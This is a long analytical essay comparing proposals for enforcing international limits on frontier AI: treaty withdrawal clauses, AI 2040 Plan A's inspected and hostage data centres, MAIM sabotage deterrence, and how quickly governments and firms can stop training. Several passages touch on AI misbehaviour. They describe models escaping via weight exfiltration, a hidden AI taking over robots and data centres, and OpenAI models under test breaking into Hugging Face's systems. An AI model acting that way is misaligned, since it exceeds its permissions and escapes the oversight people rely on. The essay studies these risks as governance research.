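Custody of the chips would reduce the need for force. The authors mention three versions, in which each country could permanently disable the other's chips, chips would stop working without regular approval from several governments, or important data centres would be located in third countries. They leave all three out of their main text because they wanted to keep to minimal methods of deterrence. Since a seizure might succeed within weeks, this looks like the wrong choice, though reliable locks on chips would take time to develop. Rival governments might also sabotage each other's projects without any treaty, and the draft is at least an attempt to limit that.

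The authors concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers and chips, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more. They argue that the other drawbacks are justified because governments would never tolerate a 10 percent chance of human extinction from any other industry. This argument is persuasive only to people who accept that estimate or something close to it. As of November 2025, the authors saw no political will for the treaty.

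### Withdrawal as an announced breakout

A country could also lawfully withdraw from the agreement and then build whatever it wanted. Other countries would not need to detect anything, because the country would have announced its departure. The treaty's notice period would guarantee them part of their warning time.

To withdraw under Article XV, a country must give 12 months' notice and claim that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Council has approved, or have them permanently disabled. Other members would normally refuse to sell it replacements, and it could still be attacked if it started dangerous AI work.

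A year's notice would give little protection unless the country's chips were removed before it left, because a country that kept them could train a large model within a month of leaving. But a government that wants to leave in order to build advanced AI has a strong reason to refuse to give up its chips. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If the United States or China wanted to leave, it would have to hand over its data centres on terms that its rival had approved. Either country would probably keep them, so what began as a lawful withdrawal would become a seizure with advance notice.

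*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal because Finke is worried about a country outside the treaty. In his scenario, the NATO members and China have signed, and a state that stayed out gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the treaty before that state overtakes them.

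He bases the four months on construction times. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, while the fastest construction of an advanced data centre so far took about four. A signatory that gave four months' notice on the day the outsider broke ground would be released by the time even the fastest project was ready. If it had to give 12 months' notice, it could remain bound for eight months after the outsider had started training.

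Four months' notice of withdrawal is short compared with other treaties. Finke reports that it falls at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the first US-Soviet treaty on reducing strategic nuclear arms required six, and the naval treaty of 1922 required two years. His figure would need to change if companies learned to build faster, or if governments could reliably predict an outside country's chip purchases. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

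The two notice periods protect against different dangers. Finke's notice period lets signatories respond quickly to an outsider, but it also lets any of them leave with its chips. A signatory that obeyed the limits until its notice ran out, then trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model on 100,000 H100s, would have the model about five months after giving notice. The others could resume their own development in the same time, which might keep them level but would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

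Finke and MIRI also assume different kinds of enforcement. Finke supposes that signatories cannot shut down one another's AI projects and obey mainly to protect their reputations. Since they also cannot reliably stop an outsider from acquiring computing power, they need to be able to withdraw. MIRI expects members to stop the outsider with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, an attack. Under its draft, leaving would be useless as a defence, because the departing country would have to give up its chips and so could not compete.

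## AI 2040 Plan A: inspected data centres within the rival's reach

One form of custody is to place important data centres in third countries. MIRI left this out of its main text, but it is central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the United States chooses wisely and other countries follow their own interests, cheating when it benefits them. In the story, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

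Both countries would declare their AI chips and move them to sites that the other side can inspect. Companies would publish what they do in their training data centres, including their training methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. They could keep building better models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Development would restart in 2040, but in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July, Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved.

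But *AI 2040 Plan A* advises against waiting too long. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan's text, gives the reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms agreements tend to collapse, dangerous AI will need less computing power every year, and a covert project using the chips that inspectors missed would eventually succeed. The pause therefore has to end before a covert project's breakout time runs out.

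### Tracing 98.5 percent of the chips

New chips are easier to track. So few factories make them that American and Chinese inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed buyer.

To find existing chips, inspectors would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and then trace most of the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 Plan A estimates that these two steps would find 98.5 percent of all AI chips. The owners would then move the chips to the licensed sites, which Alexander calls "whitesites". He expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

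The 98.5 percent figure is fairly cautious by the project's own estimates. Its supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 percent that inspectors are assumed to miss is just above that range.

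Smuggled chips are a good test of the estimate because the buyer in the maker's records often doesn't end up with the chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. AI 2040 Plan A projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be a third of 1 percent of that.

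But smuggling could grow along with the total. In the scenario, China holds about 8 percent of the world's computing capacity before the deal, or 16 million H100-equivalents. If a third of that were still smuggled, the smuggled share would be more than 5 million, almost twice the top of the supplement's range. This is an upper limit on what a government could hide, and an unlikely one, because many smuggled chips probably sit in large data centres that inspectors could find anyway. But the calculation shows that the 98.5 percent figure depends on enforcing export controls well before the deal.

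### Open breakout in weeks, then hours

Plan A makes an open breakout at declared sites more dangerous every year because it slows the development of new algorithms while letting countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, calculates this effect from the project's own figures.

The plan's supplement projects that the world's computing capacity will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It then grows roughly 100-fold again by 2040, through one more year at the same rate and six at a much slower one. The project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final run-up to superintelligence, through automated AI research, about five times as fast. By that estimate, 100 times as much compute makes it 25 times as fast, and 10,000 times as much makes it about 600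 times as fast.

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the final run-up | Breakout time if it was one year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | 12 months |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

Kokotajlo's own illustration is milder, with a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 perhaps one month from it in 2033. Nobody has observed such a run-up, and the rule of five for every ten may not hold over a ten-thousandfold increase. But the project's founder and its critics agree that breakout time would shrink. Published research shortens it further, since a violator could immediately use all the methods that regulators had judged too dangerous.

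AI 2040 Plan A proposes letting each side destroy the other's new data centres, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. In one version, American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Politicians may not trust a lock that somebody might hack, so Plan A also proposes a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese troops could reach them, and China would build its own in Canada. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to spread atomic plants among countries, but Plan A goes further by placing each side's data centres within reach of its rival's army.

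Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck their own chips before the troops arrived, which would have the same result. He prefers seizure to missile strikes on data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, because it is less likely to start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for other hosts, and he thinks several countries would want the money and influence. Host countries would also gain the power to seize the data centres themselves.

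Each country would keep as many chips as it had before the deal, stored where its rival could not destroy them. Destroying the violator's other chips would therefore, at best, return breakout time to about one year, as it was in 2030, minus the time saved by whatever the violator has learned since.

### Fitting a response into two weeks

Detection should be fast at the declared sites. Kokotajlo argues that monthly audits would give a violator a month to work between visits, and that a small group of auditors could be fooled by a dangerous experiment presented as safety research. Under the plan, each training site would publish its activity logs in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could check them for violations.

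Davidson doubts that this would work against a government that meant to cheat. Before it started cheating, the government could tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. It could secretly disable the chips' locks and fly in troops to defend the site. It could also copy out the model's weights and new methods before the data centre was destroyed. *Introducing Plan A* describes some protection against this copying. The sites' network connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for drives. These measures are meant to stop AI models from escaping. The site's owner would be harder to stop, since it employs the staff.

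Suppose the other government needs two days to confirm what it has seen, three to decide and one to destroy the chips. Those six days fit easily into the two weeks available in 2033, but by 2040, with only about 14 hours available, the response would come more than five days too late. If the chips needed a fresh code every hour, withholding it would stop them within an hour, leaving about 13 hours to notice the violation and decide. A government might manage that in a missile attack, where it has rehearsed the decision and radar provides the evidence, but it is hard to imagine in a dispute about a training run.

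Forethought suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would remove the decision delay, but a fault in the monitoring could set off an attack on another country's property. Governments that distrust remote locks on chips would probably distrust this more.

The arrangement becomes more complicated if a third power catches up. If Europe did, for example, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and others within China's. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's capacity and would depend on China to destroy the rest.

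### Whether a government would go through with it

The name comes from nuclear deterrence, in which a country refrains from a nuclear attack because it expects one in return. Under Plan A, however, fear of retaliation protects the violator, because a country that destroys the violator's data centres must expect to lose its own.

Destroying the data centres would cause enormous losses, because in the scenario AI does nearly all work by 2036 or 2037 and only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs. Davidson adds that the violator's chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy, would also have to be destroyed, because the violator could otherwise use them to rebuild quickly. He notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its chip sales, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale.

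Kokotajlo replies that the cost is intended. If destroying the data centres were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants it to be so expensive that they would do it only to prevent something they feared more, and would settle other disputes by ordinary bargaining. He concedes that if a new American president said companies now had a safe way to build superintelligence, other governments might be worried but not certain, and might let it happen and hope. He thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because it would have had several more years to study the problem.

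That is a fair defence of the pause, but it supports the threat of destruction less well, because the threat is most credible when the danger is beyond doubt. A violator would try to keep the danger in doubt for the two weeks or less it needed to break out.

The threat is also unequal. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing capacity and China has 20 percent. If both sides lost their new data centres and fell back on their stored chips, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to about ten to one, so China would have good reason to hesitate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted in reply to the plan, raises the opposite worry that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both sides' data centres even if nobody had cheated.

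A false alarm could have the same result. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that easily destroyed data centres would tempt governments to strike or seize them early. Nuclear submarines are stabilizing because they survive a first attack, so their owner can wait. An owner who expected to lose a data centre soon would have a strong reason to use it before then.

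### A covert project on the untraced chips

AI 2040 Plan A also includes a branch of the story in which the Chinese government cheats secretly. It builds a data centre under a hydroelectric power station, which supplies the electricity, and fills it with smuggled chips. Plan A works out how much power the site would need, how the chips would get there, and how fast research would go.

The supplement's median estimate of how many chips China could divert was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. The branch uses about 500,000. The world as a whole has 200 million, and AI 2040 Plan A expects about half of them to go to AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing capacity that all the open projects use for research.

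With so little, it would need well over a decade by AI 2040 Plan A's calculations. One reader worked out from the branch that it would match the best human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. That is about four years after the planned restart, so by the paper's figures the open projects would reach superintelligence first.

The estimates of detection are less exact. One author said it seemed very likely that outsiders would discover a project of this size, but that the team was less sure they would find it after the chips had been diverted. The team expects better tools by 2040, such as reliable lie detectors and ways of checking data centres without exposing private data. Nobody knows whether the lie detectors will work. If they don't, the other parties might learn of the project only when it succeeded, and the defence would depend entirely on the project being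 slow.

### Why ten years instead of one

The same reader could not see why a covert project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence. In AI 2040 Plan A, an unrestricted race produces superintelligence in 2030 or 2031, and the plan takes full effect in early 2030, when the world would be only about a year of work away. The covert project could also use the research that everyone else has to publish.

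An author replied that compute largely determines the speed of progress, and the covert project has very little of it. He acknowledged that published algorithms would help the project, and said this is a main reason the plan relies on more chips for progress and holds back new algorithms. A covert project could get algorithms through spying, but it could not get a data centre that way.

The project's rule that ten times the compute gives five times the speed allows a rough check. Suppose the leading company in an open race has a fifth of the computing capacity used for research, or 20 million H100-equivalents. That is 40 times the covert project's 500,000, so by the rule the covert project would be about 13 times slower and would need about 13 years to do one year of the leader's work. The answer is therefore consistent with the project's other figures.

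It is much less comfortable with more chips. The last column of the table assumes that the covert project can take half of its remaining work from published research.

| H100-equivalents hidden | Share of the world's 200 million | Years needed without outside help | Years needed if published research does half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1 percent | 25 | 12.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.25 percent | 13 | 6.5 |
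| 1.5 million | 0.75 percent | 6 | 3 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4 percent | 4 | 2 |

A project that started in 2030 would finish in about 2036, during the pause, with either 1.5 million chips (the median before detection) or 500,000 chips and a lot of help from published papers.

A covert project would be slower than the table suggests. It would struggle to replace its chips, while the leader in an open race would keep adding more. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that most AI chips fail after about five years, and with inspectors in every factory, new ones would be hard to steal. The project also could not rely on renting the expert-level models, because the public versions are supposed to be bad at AI research.

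The answer is weakest on how much the published research would help the covert project. AI 2040 Plan A proposes that regulators steer companies towards improvements that are useless on a small scale or hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training tasks. Publishing everything should also discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, since competitors could use them straight away. But according to a comment under the announcement, one author has accepted that limiting the help to a covert project would depend mostly on regulation. If regulators let one major advance through, the covert project would get it on the day of publication.

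Kokotajlo's broader argument for the plan is that anyone who thinks a small hidden site could reach superintelligence in two years should expect unrestrained giant data centres to do it in a few months. So the more dangerous covert projects are, the more dangerous it is to have no agreement. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not make a covert project any slower. People who find the two-year figure plausible might reasonably want a stricter treaty than Plan A.

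Kokotajlo and the commenter who raised chip failures also disagree about how much a successful covert project could do. Kokotajlo thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of expert-level AI, but might give it a large one if everyone else had shut AI down. The commenter thinks the advantage would be larger under Plan A, because a hidden AI that was cleverer than the others could take over some of the existing robots and data centres. After a shutdown, it would first have to build them where satellites could see.

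### More chips or better algorithms

Plan A's reliance on chips lengthens breakout time for a covert project and shortens it for an open one. Davidson would do the opposite, at least at first. He would ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, countries would need a long time to build before they could race at full speed. Covert projects would learn more under his deal, though he thinks better security and software designed for special hardware could limit this.

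Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with such a version, but he prefers his own for several reasons. Governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, because existing safety methods may not work on them. Some safety methods may also make AI ten times less efficient, so companies could use them only if they had plenty of chips.

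These are serious advantages for safety research, but Davidson's sequence seems better for enforcement. Governments that start without new data centres can allow them later if the locks and monitoring prove reliable. If governments allow building first and the locks don't work, they must persuade companies to tear down very valuable property at a time when breakout could take two weeks.

### Who decides that a violation has occurred

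Inspectors and published logs can show what a data centre is doing, but the plan has no procedure for deciding whether that activity is forbidden. Each country regulates its own companies, and the governments settle their differences by bargaining.

In an example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let models keep learning while they work. The method would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety checks that developers run before releasing a model, and it would help any covert project. Chinese regulators think it is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

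*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is hardly an agreement. Treaties normally limit how countries may use their power against each other, as the World Trade Organization's rules for settling disputes are meant to do. Under the plan, two governments would put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing what would happen between a complaint and the destruction of the data centres. The essay argues that this gap is probably not an oversight, since any rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

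One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. He invited critics to suggest something better, and argued that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case.

The essay then compares AI with nuclear weapons. Radar stations can show both sides that missiles are in the air. For AI, the closest substitute would be a panel of quarrelling experts who concluded that the equivalent of a launch might have happened. The decision delay could therefore be long even if the logs appeared quickly.

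Smaller violations could take months to sort out. Another commenter on the announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a technique for making its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the technique also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. A month later, signs appear that it makes models more deceptive. After another month the regulator calls the president, who is busy with a war. The commenter thinks that governments could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress through this kind of enforcement, and would have more success controlling chips and factories.

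The objection is right about disputes like these. If the parties agreed on a list of forbidden practices in advance, they could settle disputes faster and companies would know what to avoid. But a tribunal would do little in an emergency. The Iran deal's dispute procedure took 65 days, and an open breakout in 2033 might take 14. In that case, Plan A in effect leaves the decision to whichever government holds the codes or has troops near the data centre. The missing procedure is more worrying because that government can act alone and fast, and only the consequences would deter it from acting on a mistake.

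### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. AI 2040 Plan A would require them to show each other where their chips are, admit inspectors and build their most valuable new property abroad. It puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

Kokotajlo now thinks the team should have had the United States begin on its own. It could, for example, make AI companies use 80 percent of their computing capacity to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, down from perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent and that compliance would be fairly easy to check. He thinks it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. If China raced ahead anyway, the United States could propose the full agreement.

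Meanwhile, the two governments could discuss in their dialogue what each would count as a dangerous training run and what evidence it would accept. Plan A leaves both questions open, and neither government would have to reveal any chips to discuss them.

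## Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Plan A starts from an agreement that puts each country's data centres within its rival's reach. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes rivals who threaten each other's AI projects without an agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a government that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project, because waiting could leave it defenceless. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

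MAIM's name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War's form of nuclear deterrence, but under MAIM the attack comes before the rival has done any harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, calls such an attack pre-emption and compares it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Why a government would not wait

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a country with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and no rival would trust its promise not to use them. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, which could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The resulting AI might also be impossible to control, so even the country's allies would have reason to worry.

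Once a project had succeeded, its owner could probably block any attack, so rivals would have to act before then. The authors believe all such projects are vulnerable now. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly.

Several specialists doubt that superintelligence would bring such dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) gives MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works with RAND, expects superintelligence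 to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country ever gets the chance to dominate all the rest at once. He adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to fear a sudden defeat so far. But a government that did fear one might attack even if its fears were wrong.

### From interference to attack

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to respond in steps. A government would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and then physically attack data centres or their power supplies. After that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacker see whether those measures are enough, but it takes time. A government that waits two weeks for an answer after each step reaches a physical attack four weeks after it begins, so if it has only three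 weeks, it must skip a step to get there in time.

The authors also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, and keep discussing this as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid hardening them against sabotage. Later they could admit inspectors and give each other off-switches for dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments had something better.

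*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that data centre security must be strong enough to keep the models away from private groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. A company would struggle to meet both requirements, because other intruders can exploit the same weaknesses that rival governments use.

### What a rival must see, and how early

Without a treaty there is no violation, so breakout time has no agreed starting point. Each government has to choose one by drawing a red line, an act it will treat as the start of a dash for superintelligence. Hendrycks proposes the point when thousands of AIs are doing fully automated research. He and Khoja say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that.

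Suppose a rival needs two months to notice a recursion, one month to decide what to do and one month to work up to a physical attack. It could attack before a six-month recursion finished. But David Abecassis, writing for himself in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), warns that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. If the recursion took three weeks, the rival would still be gathering evidence when the project finished. To act in time, the rival would have to attack before the recursion began, judging only by what the existing models could do.

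That would be difficult to judge. A better general model is usually better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended, so a ban on research ability would rule out most progress. Developers can improve a model considerably after its first training, so an early test may underestimate its eventual abilities. A country could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude's share of Anthropic's programming, for example, rose gradually, and a foreign government could not have pointed to a single day when the company had crossed a line.

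Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would meet a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Vagueness may well make a rival cautious. But it also means officials in the threatening government will still be arguing about the threshold when the evidence arrives, which lengthens the decision delay when time is short.

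Some of the most important AI progress is hard to detect by satellite. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms and use of data could matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. To follow such work, a government would need good sources inside many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States alone. The laboratories might spread false information, and spies who could watch the research could also steal it.

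Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence if the only alternative is an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing if governments could instead have a treaty with on-site inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, since a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to see.

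Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. That would lengthen breakout time by at least four months, which is Finke's figure for the fastest a data centre can be built. But many large data centres already exist, and most of what they do is harmless. A government that adopted this line today would have to attack them all or find an agreed way to control them.

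### How much time an attack buys

An attack delays a project by at most the time the project needs to recover. The table is based on four assumptions: the project is six months from superintelligence when it is attacked, its speed depends only on its number of chips, replacing lost chips takes a year, and copies of the model's weights survive, as they probably would.

| Effect of the attack | Time until the project finishes | Delay |
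|---|---|---|
| Spoils two weeks of training | 6.5 months | 2 weeks |
| Destroys 11 percent of the chips | 6.7 months | 3 weeks |
| Destroys half the chips | 12 months | 6 months |
| Destroys all the chips | 18 months | 12 months |
| Destroys all the chips, but better methods then cut the remaining work to a third | 14 months | 8 months |

The first row is roughly what Abecassis expects from interference with a training run. Developers watch their runs closely, so they would probably notice the damage and restart from the last good copy. The second row uses a figure from the computer worm Stuxnet, which he says probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The last row uses MIRI's estimate of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. A project that had lost its chips would find fewer improvements itself, but it could still use what other researchers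 published.

Some forms of pressure last longer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful countries could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, which would prolong rebuilding. A government could also claim to have tampered with a rival's model. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the rival might then not trust the model with military work, even if the claim were false.

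When the delay ends, the attacker faces the same decision again, but a second attack would probably achieve less because the target would have learned to spread out its chips and hide its work. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects but did not stop them.

This weakens the threat as well as the attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a country that gives up its AI project in response to a threat loses the same thing as one whose project is wrecked. It may therefore decide to carry on and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful in that case, because the rival would have to spend money on defences, might choose less dangerous kinds of research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They could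 be right, but then MAIM would slow the race without ending it, and its value would depend on what governments did with the extra months.

### Hardened sites and nuclear escalation

If companies protect their projects well enough against spies and hackers, rivals are left with only the more violent steps. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that the standoff would then rest on the threat of missile attacks alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening is slow and expensive, and would put a country behind in the race. Their answer may hold for a few years, but a government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would have good reason to harden its projects anyway.

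An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could also start a nuclear war. The American government said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to risk American domination rather than attack. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues feared MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

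The authors reply that a bid for total dominance is close to an act of war, and that governments will come to see it that way. They note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that gradual steps would let each side show how serious it was before anyone fired a missile, though this depends on having time for those steps.

Delaney gives the theory about a 25 percent chance of describing what will happen, which he gets by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that the theory can be unlikely to hold even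 if each step is more likely than not.

RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States spread out, conceal and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want projects and defences that can survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by launching one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States reassure its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. Delaney doubts that any promise could bind a country too strong for others to punish, but he suggests training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

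Resilience makes sense if the main danger is a panicked attack and progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, hardened and hidden sites would protect the project that everyone needs to stop. They would also lengthen the detection delay under any later treaty.

### False alarms under short warning

A short breakout time leaves less time to check the evidence before using force, even though it also seems to favour force, since sanctions and negotiations would come too late. A mistaken missile strike does far more harm than mistaken sanctions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are hard to count and that tests of them are often wrong, so the risk of miscalculation could be especially great when leaders have to decide quickly.

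Suppose that ten of every 100 alarming reports about a rival's AI project are true. With three months to investigate, analysts confirm nine of the ten true reports and wrongly confirm five of the 90 false ones. If the government attacks whenever they confirm a report, about a third of its attacks are mistakes. With only a week, they still confirm nine true reports but wrongly confirm 27 false ones, so three quarters of the attacks are mistakes.

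Whether to attack depends on the chance *p* that the report is true. A government that simply compares expected harms would attack if

*p × harm from a missed dash > (1 − p) × harm from a mistaken attack*

After the one-week investigation, *p* is one in four, so an attack makes sense only if missing a real dash would be more than three times as bad as attacking by mistake. That is far from obvious, since a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could end in nuclear war. But a government that expects a missed dash to lead to permanent subjugation may well believe it, and attack on poor evidence. Its rival can work this out too, and AI Frontiers' article describes how each side might then strike first because it expects the other to.

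Custody makes mistakes less harmful. If both governments held working off-switches for each other's large data centres, one of them could stop a suspicious project for a week while inspectors looked at it. The 27 false alarms would then cause 27 weeks of lost work at one site or another, which is a serious loss but would not start a war. The project also could not advance during the shutdown, so the investigation could come after the response. When breakout time is short, a response has to be fast, and when the evidence is poor it should also be reversible. Force is fast but not reversible, so short warning is a better argument for custody than for sabotage.

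Governments have to set up custody before the crisis, but under MAIM they have not agreed to anything. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fear of sabotage would lead them to negotiate. It might, but it also gives each government a reason to hide its chips, where no off-switch could reach them.

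## Firms: how long detection and reporting took in 2026

A government can use its own laws to shut down a company's data centres on its territory, whereas shutting down a rival state's would require that state's consent or an attack. Within days, police can enter the building with a warrant, the electricity supplier can cut the power, and officials can seize the machines. The company has no army, and its directors can go to prison. Ordinary law can therefore deal with a breakout time of a few months, or even weeks, if the government finds out early enough.

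This holds only while the government wants to stop the company. If the government secretly supports the project, the other treaty parties are again dealing with a state rather than just a company.

### How fast a government can act

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a firm can respond. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the withdrawal the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used existing law, most likely a 2018 export control act that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had regularly sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China. It withdrew the order on June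 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Anthropic complied although it thought the evidence was weak. The order restricted who could use the models, so it probably would not have stopped the company's American staff from training the next one. A company determined to finish a forbidden model might stall instead of complying, and officials would then have to find and stop the training themselves.

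Even the owner of a model can need days to stop all work on it. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company recognised its part on July 20, reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, and stopped training the main model on July 25. On July 29 it found one more version still running. Officials with a warrant would know the company's systems less well and depend on its staff to identify each copy.

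### Four incidents and their dates

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI models got into outside organisations' computers without permission. None was a treaty violation, but they are still useful evidence. The companies held all the logs, and the cases show how long they took to notice something serious in those logs and how long governments then waited to hear about it.

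| Incident | Event | Company discovered it | Report to a government | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
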